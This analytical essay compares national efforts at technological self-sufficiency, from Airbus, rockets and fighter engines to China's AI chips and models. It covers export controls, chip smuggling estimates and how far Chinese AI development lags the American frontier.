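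Russia lost its Western suppliers almost completely. Its regional jet, the Superjet, entered service in 2011 with Franco-Russian engines, and its manufacturer built more than 200. Russia certified the larger MC-21 with American engines in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. After the invasion, Western companies stopped supplying both aircraft, and the manufacturers had to replace the engines and dozens of other systems and repeat much of the testing.

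By October 2026 the all-Russian Superjet had completed 79% of its certification tests and the MC-21 38%, according to Ilyukhin (2026), in *В Росавиации рассказали о сертификационных испытаниях Superjet и МС-21*. A month later Rostec, the state company behind both aircraft, said that the MC-21 had made more than 60% of the required flights, according to Kommersant's *Самолет МС-21 выполнил более 60% полетов по программе сертификации* (2026). The two MC-21 figures presumably measure different things. Airlines had not received the new version of either aircraft, and Rostec's head expected the first deliveries in the second half of 2027. The Superjet's Russian engine is already certified, and the first two production engines arrived in August, according to Karpenko (2026), in *Импортозамещенный SJ-100 может быть сертифицирован в I квартале 2027 года*. If the schedule holds, replacing the foreign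 parts in aircraft that Russian engineers had already designed and flown will have taken more than five years.

| Outcome | Airbus | C919 | Superjet and MC-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working product | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Parity with the leader | Yes | Partly | No |
| Independence from foreign inputs | Partly | No | Partly |
| Survival | Yes | Too early to say | Too early to say |

The C919 gets partial credit for parity mainly because its engine is imported. COMAC could replace it with a Chinese one, but CAPA thinks using more domestic systems might make it harder to win customers abroad. Russia's government has chosen independence, which has meant several years without new aircraft. Airbus never faced this choice. It bought American parts from the beginning, and Washington fought it with trade complaints and tariffs but let American companies keep supplying it, presumably because its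 owners were American allies and the suppliers earned a great deal from it.

### Why the partnership held

Airbus's partners divided the aircraft into large sections, and each became expert in its own. British factories made the wings, German ones most of the fuselage, Spanish ones parts of the tail, and French ones the cockpit section. A government that left would have lost skilled jobs, and the others would have had to learn its part of the work. When Britain left in 1969, Hawker Siddeley stayed on as the wing maker, so the project did not have to start again and Britain could rejoin easily. Airlines dealt with a single sales organisation in Toulouse instead of negotiating with four countries.

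The partners also found it fairly easy to agree on what to build. Seabright notes that an airline's requirements are simple to state: the plane must carry a given number of passengers a given distance, safely and at reasonable speed, on as little fuel as possible. In 2005 President Chirac compared Quaero, a Franco-German search engine meant to rival Google, to the "magnificent success of Airbus". Within a year the French team wanted to focus on image and video search and the German team on text search, and they separated, according to an essay by the investment firm Air Street Press. Unidata, the European computer venture of the 1970s, lasted only a little longer.

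Patient governments mattered too, although patience can also keep a bad project alive. Seabright finds no evidence that politicians are worse than private investors at choosing projects, but they are much worse at ending them. Airbus had too few home airlines to keep it in business, so it had to sell to foreign ones, which was a useful check. The French Treasury's *Lessons from Past Industrial Policies*, which covers eight countries, similarly suggests that tough commercial and technical targets help such programmes succeed.

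Airbus added one airliner maker, shared by four states, none of which makes large airliners alone any more. Four governments that pooled their AI programmes in the same way, as some Europeans propose, would add at most one frontier developer. They would also have much less time to make it work. The A300 was still competitive when it began to sell in large numbers, five years after its first delivery, but no AI model would still be competitive five years after its release.

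## Space rockets and jet engines

India and South Korea launch satellites on their own rockets. They also design fighter aircraft, but they buy the engines from abroad. India's planned Tejas Mk2 and South Korea's KF-21 both use the American F414, made by GE Aerospace. Rocket and jet engines have a lot in common, including fast-spinning turbines and metals that must survive extreme temperatures, and governments have refused to export both. Yet fourteen states have reached orbit with their own launchers, while only about five (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) can develop a modern fighter engine alone.

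### Who has reached orbit

| Year | State | First successful launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Soviet Union | Sputnik |
| 1958 | United States | Juno I |
| 1965 | France | Diamant A |
| 1970 | Japan | Lambda-4S |
| 1970 | China | Long March 1 |
| 1971 | United Kingdom | Black Arrow |
| 1980 | India | SLV |
| 1988 | Israel | Shavit |
| 2009 | Iran | Safir |
| 2012 | Italy | Vega |
| 2012 | North Korea | Unha-3 |
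| 2013 | South Korea | Naro-1 |
| 2018 | New Zealand | Electron |
| 2026 | Germany | Spectrum |

Some of these entries are debatable. Italy led the Vega project, but the rocket flew from French Guiana as part of a European programme. New Zealand's Electron comes from Rocket Lab, which is headquartered in the United States, and South Korea's Naro-1 had a Russian first stage. The table counts the Soviet Union once, although Russia and Ukraine both inherited its rockets.

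Sanctions and refusals to help did not stop more countries from developing orbital rockets. Iran and North Korea both reached orbit while under sanctions. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch two Franco-German communications satellites only if their owners did not use them commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to pay for the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

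Britain is the only state that reached orbit and then gave up launching altogether. The government cancelled Black Arrow in July 1971 because American rockets were cheaper, and engineers launched the last one that October because they had already built it. Brazil tried for much longer but never reached orbit. Its VLS-1 rocket failed in 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 a third one exploded on the launch pad, killing 21 people. Many of them were the project's engineers and technicians, so Brazil also lost much of the experience it had gained. It later cancelled the rocket.

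At least four other states did substantial work and stopped. Iraq tested the first stage of a launcher in 1989, and South Africa flew test rockets in 1989 and 1990 before cancelling its programme in 1994. Argentina scrapped the missile it had hoped to base a launcher on, and Spain never flew its Capricornio launcher. Excluding the two pioneers, 12 of these 17 states (71%) succeeded. Excluding Italy and New Zealand as well, because they had foreign partners, lowers the rate to 67%. Both rates are probably too high because they omit forgotten failures, but they are still above the 56% success rate for states that started nuclear weapons programmes.

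Reaching orbit has also become easier. Germany's Isar Aerospace did it on its second attempt, eight years after its founding, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) article *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe* (2026). The start-up had public funding from ESA, but it did something only superpowers could do in the 1950s. Reaching orbit 69 years after the Soviet Union did not put Germany at a technical disadvantage.

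### India's cryogenic engine

By the late 1980s India could launch small satellites into low orbits, but it paid foreign companies to launch its heavy communications satellites, which need a much higher orbit. To launch them itself, it wanted a cryogenic engine for the top stage of a new rocket, the GSLV. The engine would burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. Hydrogen stays liquid only below about −253°C, so the tanks, pumps and valves have to work in extreme cold close to a very hot flame.

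The advantage is efficiency, which engineers measure as specific impulse, the number of seconds for which a kilogram of propellant can produce a kilogram of thrust. India's later cryogenic engine has a specific impulse of 454 seconds, while propellants that are liquid at ordinary temperatures give about 300. The rocket equation shows how much this matters:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(gain in speed ÷ (9.81 × specific impulse))

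Suppose the top stage and its satellite together weigh 15 tonnes and have to gain 4,000 metres a second. A cryogenic engine with a specific impulse of 454 seconds leaves about 6.1 tonnes (41%) after the burn, while an engine with a specific impulse of 300 seconds leaves only about 3.9 tonnes (26%). Hydrogen needs bulkier tanks, which use up part of the difference, but the rest can go to a heavier satellite.

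In January 1991 the Indian space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy engines from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos, together with the technology to make them. The United States objected that the deal broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states to limit exports that could help others build missiles. India replied, with some justification, that the engines were impractical for missiles because their fuel would boil away while the missile waited for launch. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies. Russia, which had inherited the contract and wanted American cooperation in space, gave way in 1993. It sold India seven finished engines but withheld the technology.

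Soviet engineers had developed the Russian engine, the KVD-1, in the 1960s for a moon rocket, but it first flew in April 2001, on the first GSLV. The top stage underperformed on that flight, and the satellite had to use its own fuel to make up some of the shortfall.

ISRO had meanwhile begun developing its own engine, the CE-7.5. Like the Russian KVD-1, it burned some of the fuel first to drive the pumps, then fed the exhaust into the main chamber. It produced slightly more thrust than the KVD-1 but weighed 435 kg, about 50% more. On its first flight, in April 2010, the hydrogen pump stopped moments after ignition and the rocket fell into the sea. On 5 January 2014 the engine worked, and the GSLV put a two-tonne communications satellite into orbit.

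India therefore waited 23 years from the original contract to fly its own cryogenic engine. The refusal explains only part of this wait, because Indian engineers would have needed several years to learn to make the engine even with Russian drawings. The GSLV could still fly, using the seven finished engines while ISRO worked on a replacement. A reasonable guess is that American pressure delayed an Indian-made engine by about ten years.

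ISRO developed its next engine, the CE-20, much faster. It flew in June 2017, with two and a half times the thrust of the CE-7.5 and a simpler cycle, and it powers the top stage of India's largest rocket, the LVM3. When Russia refused to launch satellites for the London-based company OneWeb in 2022, OneWeb moved some of them to the LVM3. India was selling launches to a Western company thirty years after the United States had tried to keep it from getting this kind of engine.

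### South Korea buys a stage, then builds one

South Korea started by buying the most difficult part of its rocket. Under a 2004 contract, the Russian company Khrunichev supplied the first stage of Naro-1, and Korean engineers built the smaller upper stage. Russia delivered the first stage already assembled and did not share the technology inside it. The rocket failed in 2009 and 2010 before reaching orbit in January 2013.

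The purchase gave South Korea a launch site and experience of running a launch, but it still needed its own large liquid-fuelled engine. It developed one with 75 tonnes of thrust and used four of them in the first stage of a new rocket, Nuri. The first Nuri fell just short of orbit in October 2021 because its top engine shut down too early. The second succeeded in June 2022, nine years after Naro-1. That gap is a fair estimate of how long South Korea took to go from having a working rocket to being able to make all of one.

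### Trailing the cheapest launchers

Reaching orbit is a fixed goal, but the price of getting there keeps falling. SpaceX first landed and recovered the lower stage of its Falcon 9 in 2015 and now reuses these stages routinely. The approximate costs below are the price of a launch divided by the heaviest load the rocket can take to low orbit.

| Launcher | Price per launch | Maximum load | Cost per kilogram |
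|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, with recovery | $70 million | 17 tonnes | $4,100 |
| GSLV | $47 million | 6 tonnes | $7,800 |
| Electron | $8 million | 0.3 tonnes | $27,000 |

The comparison is rough because the Indian figure is a government's cost, while the other two are commercial prices, and Electron's customers also pay extra to choose their orbit and date. But the gap in experience is just as large. The GSLV had made 20 flights by the end of October 2026, 14 of them fully successful, and Nuri made four from 2021 to 2025. Falcon 9 flew more than 150 times in 2025.

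Most national launchers would lose their customers if they had to compete on price. They survive because governments want to be able to launch military and other official satellites without asking another country, and a rocket that costs twice as much can still do that. If success meant matching the cheapest launcher's price, nearly all the states in the first table would fail.

### What makes a fighter engine hard

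A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Hotter gas gives more thrust for the engine's weight. In India's Kaveri fighter engine, the gas was meant to reach the turbine at 1,427°C, above the melting point of a typical nickel alloy used in the blades. The best American engines run even hotter. The blades also spin thousands of times a minute, which puts each one under enormous tension.

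Engineers combine several methods to keep the blades intact. They pass cooler air from the compressor through narrow channels inside each blade and out through tiny holes, so that it forms a protective film over the surface. They add a ceramic coating. They also grow each blade as a single crystal of metal, because ordinary metal consists of many small crystals and tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them. To produce a single crystal with hollow channels inside it, a foundry has to control the cooling of the molten metal very precisely, and it has to repeat this thousands of times.

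The parts also have to fit together almost perfectly. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, write in The Washington Post's *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* that an error of a tenth of a millimetre can make an engine stall. Testing is expensive too, because engineers need chambers that reproduce the thin, cold air at high altitude and an aircraft that can carry the new engine alongside its normal ones.

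Jet engines probably differ from rocket engines most in how reliable they have to be. A rocket engine like the KVD-1 burns for about 13 minutes and never flies again, while a fighter engine has to run for thousands of hours. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine, such as the American F-35. If each engine had that chance of failing on each flight, a single-engine fighter would lose its engine about once in 1,000 flights, while a twin-engine fighter would lose both about once in a million, provided the failures were independent.

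Some of the required knowledge is not written down. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, give the example of an employee with thirty years in manufacturing, who can see that one design will be easier to make than another but may not be able to explain why. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. When the US Navy began refurbishing nuclear warheads in the 1990s, it could not reproduce a material called Fogbank that American workers had made in the 1980s. The records were poor and most of the specialists had left. The work took about ten years. The Gillis give its cost as $69 million in one account and more than $90 million in the other.

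### India's Kaveri

India authorised full development of the Kaveri jet engine in 1989 for its new light fighter, the Tejas. The Gas Turbine Research Establishment (GTRE), a state laboratory, was to finish it by December 1996 for 3.8 billion rupees, but only ran the first complete engine that year. Turbine blades kept failing, and the laboratory had to buy blades from the French company Snecma. American sanctions after India's nuclear tests in 1998 caused further delays. India had no high-altitude test facility, so it tested the engine in Russia, where it failed in 2004.

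By then India had chosen a substitute, the F404, a GE engine that first ran in 1978. Tejas prototypes flew with it, and India ordered more for the production aircraft. In 2008 India formally separated the Kaveri from the Tejas programme. Government auditors later found that the laboratory had spent 18.9 billion rupees, five times the original budget, and had met two of its six milestones by July 2009. The engine weighed 1,235 kg instead of the planned 1,100 kg and was producing 70 to 75 kilonewtons of thrust. The design target was 81 kilonewtons, and the air force by then wanted 90 or more.

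The target had therefore risen while the engineers were still trying to reach it. In February 2026 they tested a new afterburner, which burns extra fuel behind the turbine and is intended to raise the thrust to between 81 and 83 kilonewtons. That would match the original specification about 29 years late. GTRE has since started on a Kaveri 2.0 with a redesigned core and single-crystal blades, which it hopes will replace the F404 when the Tejas is refitted. It is also adapting the old engine, without an afterburner, for a drone.

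A small budget explains part of the failure. GTRE's director, S. V. Ramana Murthy, has put spending on the Kaveri at about $239 million, compared with $1.6 billion for the European EJ200. Even with half a century of experience, Snecma needed nearly 13 years to take its M88 from the first bench test to limited production. India attempted more with fewer resources of almost every kind, and it resisted foreign partners until the problems had become serious.

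### China's WS-10 and WS-15

Gilli and Gilli cite a figure of $22 billion for China's spending on fighter engines from 2010 to 2015, roughly ninety times what India spent on the Kaveri. China's main engine, the WS-10, drew on the design of the CFM56, a Western airliner engine, and first ran in the 1990s. China had hoped to use it in the J-11B, its version of a Russian fighter, but early engines were so unreliable that the air force continued to rely on Russian ones. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for the engines in the Russian original.

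*Buy, Build, or Steal*, written when China's J-20 stealth fighter was still a prototype, found that the J-11B and J-10 both relied on imported Russian engines. In *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter*, Sirrs argued that engines would hold back China's future jets, based on earlier attempts by Argentina, Egypt and India to build their own fighters. Egypt developed an engine for a fighter in the 1960s, then abandoned the whole project. India had hoped to use the same engine in its Marut fighter, but throughout its service the Marut used British-designed engines that were too weak for it.

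China intended the J-20 to use the WS-15, an engine that would let it fly faster than sound without an afterburner. A WS-15 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and the J-20 entered service in 2017 with weaker engines. At an air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian engines.

The WS-10 then improved considerably. China now fits it to new J-10, J-15, J-16 and J-20 fighters, and had built about 500 J-20s by mid-2026. It probably helped that China first used the WS-10 in the twin-engined J-11, where a pilot could usually get home after losing one engine, and put it in the single-engined J-10 several years later. India had only the single-engined Tejas, so the Kaveri had to be reliable from the start. The WS-15 is now in initial production, about twenty years after its first run.

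### Has complexity made copying harder?

Gilli and Gilli use China's difficulties to challenge the idea that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy the leader. They argue that copying helps only if the follower has the skills and facilities to use foreign knowledge, and if that knowledge spreads easily. Both conditions have become harder to meet as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. More parts can interfere with each other in many more ways, and engineers discover most of these by building and testing.

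Their evidence comes from two cases. Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. German shipbuilders could draw on existing strengths in steel and chemicals. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, both fleets hit with a little over 2% of their shells. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and had much more help. It obtained about 50 terabytes of stolen American data, bought Russian engines to study and hired foreign engineers. After twenty years, its aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22.

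The comparison between Germany and China is weaker than it looks. The Gillis treat China as the easier case partly because its economy grew by 3,092% from 1991 to 2017, while Germany's grew by 88% from 1890 to 1916. But growth is fastest from a low base, and Germany started as one of the world's leading industrial countries. Some of China's delay may therefore be due to its lower starting point rather than the complexity of the aircraft. Two cases also cannot establish a trend over a century, especially when one is a ship and the other an aircraft.

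China's progress since 2019 has made the more pessimistic parts of the article out of date. It quoted experts who thought China was unlikely to narrow an engine gap of one to two generations soon, and the Gillis doubted that China's stopgap engines were very reliable. Within a few years China was putting those engines in most of its new fighters. But the Gillis claimed only that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time or at a fraction of the cost, not that it was bound to fail, and the history of the engines supports that claim. The WS-10 came into regular use around 2010, some 25 years after the Russian engine it replaced. The WS-15 is arriving about 20 years after the F-22's engine entered service, and the United States has had a newer engine, in the F-35, since 2015.

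In their Washington Post article, the Gillis also suggest that stolen information is most useful to a country that is "almost there" and has only a few problems left to solve. This fits the later Chinese record quite well. Espionage could not replace decades of trial and error, but it may have become more valuable as China's own engineers improved.

### One threshold and one moving target

| Outcome | India's launchers | South Korea's launchers | Kaveri | WS-10 and WS-15 |
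|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working product | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parity with the leader | No | No | No | Partly |
| Independence from foreign inputs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Survival | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The launchers score "no" for parity because they are expensive and fly infrequently, though they still work. The Chinese engines get partial credit because the WS-15 is close in type to an American engine still in service, but its performance in regular use is not yet known. The Kaveri's score could rise if its drone version or its successor enters service.

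India shows the contrast between the two technologies especially clearly because the same government ran both programmes. Being refused cryogenic technology delayed India's rocket programme by years, but the problem had hardly changed by the time its engineers solved it in 2014. Engineers on the Kaveri jet engine also made progress, but the air force raised its requirements and foreign engines kept improving.

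Another possible explanation is that India had a stronger reason to persist with the rocket, because the United States refused to let it have cryogenic engine technology but was usually willing to sell it finished jet engines. Foreign engines probably made it easier to give up on the Kaveri. But China persisted even though it could buy good engines from Russia, and it had far more money and orders for hundreds of aircraft. A refusal can also create a strong motive without making the replacement quick, as Russia found with its airliners after Western suppliers withdrew their engines.

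AI resembles rockets in one way and jet engines in another. An AI developer needs only one successful training run, because it can then copy the finished model at almost no cost, whereas an engine maker must manufacture thousands of perfect turbine blades. A new AI developer may therefore be able to catch up faster than China did in engines. But its rivals also keep improving, and much faster than the leading engine makers do. An engine twenty years behind the best can still power a useful fighter, but an AI model has to be much closer to the frontier to be useful.

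## China's AI chips and AI models

China's newest fighter engine reached production about twenty years after its American counterpart. The gaps in AI are much shorter. Chinese AI chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, while Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers have kept their models this close mostly by training on foreign chips, so the chip and model programmes need separate scores.

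### From state funds to export controls

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted them. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion), and it added larger ones in 2019 and 2024. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials within ten years.

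Huawei, a maker of phones and telecoms equipment, introduced its first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactured it. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist that year, and in 2020 it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. In October 2022 it extended the restrictions to all of China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the new rules banned exports of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, from 2020. The rules also restricted the machines that make advanced chips.

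Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, but also got round the rules. McGuire writes that in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, despite the ban. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through a shell company in 2024. Huawei also stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted that too in December 2024. Analysts who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

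### Lithography, yield and memory

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC has to use older machines and expose each layer several times to draw very fine lines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this gap to last until 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced machines before then.

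The next problem is yield, the share of dies that work. A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. If defects occur at random, the relationship is roughly:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² AI die would have a yield of only 12%. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18% for a 665 mm² die, the size in the Ascend 910C, and 35% for a 400 mm² die, the size Huawei chose for the newer Ascend 950. The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon per wafer, but each chip contains less silicon.

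High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest constraint at present. It consists of memory dies stacked on top of each other right beside the processor, and it supplies data much faster than ordinary memory can. A processor without enough of it spends much of its time waiting. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, produced very little HBM at the start of 2026, so Huawei split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and is best at reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of computing but less movement of data. The 950DT has HBM and is better at writing the answer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with memory from several sources:

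| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smugglers | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips therefore depend on foreign memory. How much of that memory is smuggled is largely a guess, but the stockpile should run out during 2026, and CXMT will then have to supply much more.

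### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million in 2026. That puts Huawei's output at under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimate. The practical gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software lets developers use more of a chip's theoretical speed. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

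Epoch AI asked how much compute Huawei could produce in 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM. The answer depends on how much usable memory each company has and how much computing its chips do per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power (the two multiplied) | About 200 times | About 100 times |

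In the 2026 column, Huawei's output is about 0.5% of Nvidia's. This is well below the 4% above because the column leaves out chips with foreign or slower memory. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have closed much of the gap in HBM, but Nvidia's chips will be even further ahead. Huawei would then produce just under a million H100-equivalents, about 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies could supply, which would cost over $40 billion, its share would still be only about 11%.

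Huawei's output would reach about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model is answering users. Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese companies also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory, so including them changes the national total less than one might expect.

### The Chinese case for faster progress

In September 2026, Huawei moved up the release dates of two Ascend AI chips. It scheduled the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR for the third quarter, one quarter early, according to the Chinese financial news report *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026). Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* that the 960PR will also be twice as fast as expected in low-precision arithmetic, which AI models use heavily.

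Memory output is rising too. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 613% higher than a year earlier, according to the Global Times article *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). CXMT credited both higher production and higher prices during a memory shortage, so its output must have grown less than its revenue. Zhang also cites estimates from the research firm IDC that Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei had 28%. These shares are based on the number of chips, not their computing power, but they suggest that Chinese customers are now buying domestic chips in large numbers.

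Sceptics have underestimated Huawei before. In December 2025, McGuire assumed that it would make 400,000 AI chips that year, and also considered a deliberately aggressive scenario of 800,000. Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000, many with foreign parts. But doubling the number hardly affected McGuire's conclusion, because even in the aggressive scenario Huawei's output was only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and fell to 2% in 2027.

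Launching chips earlier does not give Huawei more memory or factory capacity. When Huawei announced the new dates, it admitted that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a shortage of components (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*). Epoch AI updated its forecast a week after the announcement and still put Huawei at under 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and around 1% in 2028 without foreign memory.

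Huawei argues more convincingly that it can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This approach works well if software can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge it.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, so failures are less serious. China took a similar approach with its WS-10 jet engine, which it first used in a twin-engined fighter. Export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei expects to use the method in AI chips from 2030, but Nvidia will probably be stacking denser layers by 2028.

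### How far behind the models are

Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so China would at times have failed the twelve-month test for a frontier-capable state. Raschka gives a lag of only 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026. The figures differ partly because Epoch AI's average includes years when Chinese developers were further behind. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have been only four months behind on average since January 2026.

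The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) compared how far Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3, from July 2026, trailed the US frontier on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short programming problems and tasks that a model carries out with software tools, and Kimi K3 is very good at both.

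Epoch AI does not choose the weights by hand. It estimates how difficult each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones (the slope), then finds the capability score that best fits all of a model's results:

expected test score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Less capable models would also do well on an easy test, so a high score on one is weak evidence of high capability. Kimi K3 did relatively badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Raschka also uses an Artificial Analysis index, but a different one meant for comparisons over time, which may be another reason the lag he estimates is shorter than Epoch AI's.

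All these measures count the time since the leaders had the same score. A government may care more about how long it will take to reach the leaders' current level. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would need about 8.6 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about five months behind when measured by past scores. If recent trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's, so we cannot yet tell from trends whether China will close the gap completely.

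### How Chinese developers came so close

Chinese developers mostly bought foreign chips. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most of Nvidia's were versions it had slowed down to comply with American rules. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading developers still train largely on Nvidia's chips and use more domestic chips to run the finished models.

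They also obtained chips that Nvidia could not legally sell them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country and comparable to what SpaceX's AI division had at the time.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled this up by assuming that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the trade. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers inside China by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000,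 which are reassuringly close, though both methods rely partly on the same press reports.

Other evidence points to a large trade. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US congressional committee cites interviews with people from eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Epoch AI reports that trade records for 2024 and 2025 show China importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

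Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow. Chinese developers therefore have more compute than the chips in China alone provide. The smuggling estimates don't include these rented chips.

Chinese developers have used their computing power efficiently. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but many of them belong to 896 specialised parts called experts. Only 16 experts process each fragment of text, which greatly reduces the computing power required. Moonshot says that this and other changes made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as its previous generation at turning computing power into capability, according to *Kimi K3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects.

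Some of these techniques came from published research. Interconnects traces one of them to academic work from late 2024, and the technique had reached frontier models by mid-2026. The leading Chinese developers also release the weights of many of their models, so rivals can study them. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba compete with each other much as Japan's computer makers did, and China's government does not depend on a single national champion the way France's did.

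Until recently, Chinese companies also had fewer users than American companies, so they could use more of their compute for training. This advantage may be disappearing. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after announcing Kimi K3 because it did not have enough compute to serve them.

### The distillation accusation

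Anthropic has accused Chinese developers several times of distilling its models, according to scaling01. If distillation explained most of China's progress, American companies could widen the gap by finding and closing the accounts used for it. Chinese developers would also find it hard to take the lead, because they would need a stronger model to learn from.

scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the scores and found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute behind them. This would fit widespread distillation. It would also fit developers training for well-known tests, or the ordinary advantage of following someone who has already found out what works. The blogger did not consider it strong evidence either.

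Interconnects replies that distillation contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". Kimi K3 ranked first in a comparison of web programming, ahead of the American models it might have been distilled from. This suggests that distillation played a limited role, but Interconnects concedes that a student model can outperform its teacher. The timing is better evidence. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and seven days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, which left little time to distill either model on a large scale.

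Moonshot could still have distilled older American models, and nobody outside the company knows what was in its training data. Distillation probably helped somewhat, but a company that collects a rival's answers still has to design and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. East German engineers also had a lot of work left to do when they copied an IBM computer, which took them thousands of person-years even though they had the machine in front of them.

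### Scoring the two programmes

| Outcome | AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A working product | Yes | Yes |
| Parity with the leader (a lag of no more than about twelve months) | No | Yes, but still months behind |
| Independence from foreign inputs | Partly | Partly |
| Survival | Yes | Yes |

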